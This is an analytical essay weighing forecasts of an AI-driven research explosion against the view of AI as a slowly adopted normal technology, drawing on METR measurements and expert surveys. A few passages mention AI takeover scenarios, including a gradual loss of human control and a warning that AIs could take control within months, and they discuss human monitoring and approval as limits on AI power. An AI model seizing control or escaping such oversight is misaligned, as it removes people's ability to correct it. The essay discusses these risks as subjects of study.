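In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do as much research as humans, a century's worth of technological progress will probably follow in less than ten years.

One way to measure AI research effort is by how many remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. The cost of running an AI of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run AIs has been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these let companies run about 25 times as many equally capable AIs as the year before. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

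MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort. That figure comes from comparing annual growth rates, which are 2,400% for AI and 4% for humans. The gap looks smaller in doubling times but is still enormous, since AI effort doubles in about two and a half months and human effort in 18 years.

Such fast growth can go almost unnoticed at first. Suppose AIs do 1% as much research as people. If their effort grows 25-fold a year, they will do a quarter as much as people after one year and about six times as much after two.

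Doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold in ten years, nearly doubling every year, to produce a century of progress.

AI could exceed this if each generation improved the next one's software in a feedback loop. The loop would sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance. If the first AI researchers doubled performance but the next generation raised it by only half, progress would soon level off. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a self-sustaining loop is about as likely as not.

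Their argument doesn't depend on the loop, which their conservative scenario leaves out. In that scenario, a shortage of electricity prevents developers from making training runs any larger, but each year algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power available to run AIs doubles. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade, which their model converts into more than 300 years of progress. Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment meant that a century of progress required a 10,000-fold increase in effort, the increase over the decade would be a thousand times larger than that.

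But the growth has to continue for years after AI catches up with human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse correctly say that total research effort would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. But that wouldn't produce a century of progress in a decade, because a hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which increases effort only about ninefold in ten years.

Research also requires experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make a drug trial shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AIs could put vast amounts of thought into designing the most useful experiments, and could often use old data or simulations instead of new experiments. A century's worth of overall progress is also possible even if medicine doesn't advance, as long as mathematics and computer science advance enough.

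This last reply does less to show that the coming decades will decide the far future. A century of mathematical progress in a decade wouldn't by itself give a dictator an automated army or settle who owns the stars, because those outcomes require robots, factories and spacecraft. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these too, because robots could eventually build the factories that make more robots. But they accept that people would have to help build the first ones, so industry would speed up gradually at first.

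They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. In August 2025 MacAskill estimated a more than 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, would start within ten years.

Other forecasters think even a smaller acceleration is unlikely to happen soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI developers would soon make as much progress in two years as they made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Such progress would be a threefold increase in the speed of AI development, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a tenfold increase across technology as a whole. However, the study covered only the next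 few years, so their prediction could still come true later.

### Measured progress in 2026

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR originally found that the best models' horizon was doubling about every seven months, but more recent estimates are about four months. In spring 2026, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

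The best models then became too capable for the test. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are worse at tasks that require judgment. For example, when METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't find any of the designs useful.

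This weakness could greatly slow AI research. Developers can train a model to write code by checking automatically whether the code works. They have no quick way to check whether a new line of research was worth pursuing, so progress in coding may not carry over to choosing what to study.

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses the company's internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the rate could be 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

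Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. It had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Zvi cites later estimates of at least 1.5 times, and then 1.7 times, from Anthropic's documentation for new models. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

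There are several reasons to be cautious about the doubling:

- METR relied on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. These tests favour work that is easy to check.
- Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.
- According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from every developer.
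- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing it could show other companies how to go faster.

Epoch AI's public index shows less sign of acceleration. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a data insight Epoch published in September 2026. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore be the company catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident only that faster growth in training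 compute was not the cause, so other kinds of spending could still explain it.

Even a real doubling in the pace of research wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion had begun, because AI can double the pace without causing it to double again. Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

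AI looks less capable in records of everyday research at AI companies than it does on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam calculates that at an 80% success rate, AI can handle real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives a figure 33 times higher for OpenAI.

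That gap is a serious problem for forecasts of full automation of AI research in 2027, but it matters much less for forecasts about 2046 or 2066. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. The real horizon would reach the benchmark's present level in 20 months if it doubled every four months, and in five years if it doubled only once a year. The delay would last several decades only if progress nearly stopped.

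Looking beyond AI companies, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI performed on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. AI improved steadily across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in particular areas. If recent trends continue, it will do most text-based tasks at a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Gradual improvement gives people some warning, but on this forecast they have only a few years to prepare.

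### AI as a normal technology

AI could become very capable and still change the world slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Their term "normal" covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet, but they expect AI's main economic and social effects to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates three stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and changes in how people and organisations work. The last stage is usually slow. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise the work around machines that each had their own power supply, as well as replace the steam engine with an electric motor.

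People are even slower to adopt a technology when its mistakes can be deadly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate to its developer, but an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to test new systems slowly.

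Test scores can also exaggerate how useful an AI will be. A model that passes the bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job, which involves more than answering exam questions. Developers can learn some things only by using a system in the world. Self-driving car developers had to put their cars on real roads, collect data about rare problems and make improvements before letting the cars drive in more places. Narayanan and Kapoor think similar limits will apply to AI in many other jobs.

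Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI can take over a company or an army only if it has the means to act, and people can restrict those means. Companies can monitor what an AI does, limit its access and require a person to approve important decisions. The two expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision. Because the change is slow, people can notice mistakes and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of failure, and oppose attempts to make AI safer by concentrating it in a few hands.

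An Astral Codex Ten post predicts that AI will spread faster than this. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage. The post gives a 25% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that this will take less than ten years.

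AI companies can adopt AI without waiting for anyone else. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The obstacles that slow hospitals therefore do little to slow AI research. Someone who wanted to use AI to seize power or build a weapon also wouldn't wait for a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have AI too, and attackers will still face real-world obstacles. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses. It is less reassuring for engineered pathogens, where Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage.

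The Forecasting Research Institute's experts are divided over how much AI will have changed the world by 2040. On average, they give a 35% chance that its impact will be comparable to electricity's, a 24% chance that it will be like that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be like that of the rise of humans. So they think a change much larger than a normal technology would bring is about as likely as one on the scale of electricity, and they expect one or the other within 14 years.

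### If change is slow

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will influence AI's long-run effects over many decades. MacAskill estimated that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value. If a rapid transition came before 2066, it could settle that whole third. If the third were instead settled evenly over the rest of the century, the next 40 years would settle about 18% of the total uncertainty, and the next 20 years about 9%. In the even case, people in the 2070s would have as much influence as people in the 2030s, and would probably know more about how to use it.

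If change is slower, donors would have more reason to save, since they could learn from the early effects of AI before spending most of their money. Early reforms would also be less likely to have permanent effects, because later generations would have more chances to undo them.

A slow change can still be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control to AI gradually. If that took a century, it could determine the far future without any particular decade being decisive.

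It also matters when AGI arrives. If it arrived in 2034 and took ten years to spread, the whole transition would fall within the next 20 years. If it arrived in 2050 and took forty years, as electricity did in factories, more than half of the transition would come after 2066.

Very fast change would also make 20 to 40 years the wrong period to focus on. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that AIs could take control within six to twelve months. If that happened, people would have only months to influence the decisive events, and nearly all of the next 40 years would come after them.
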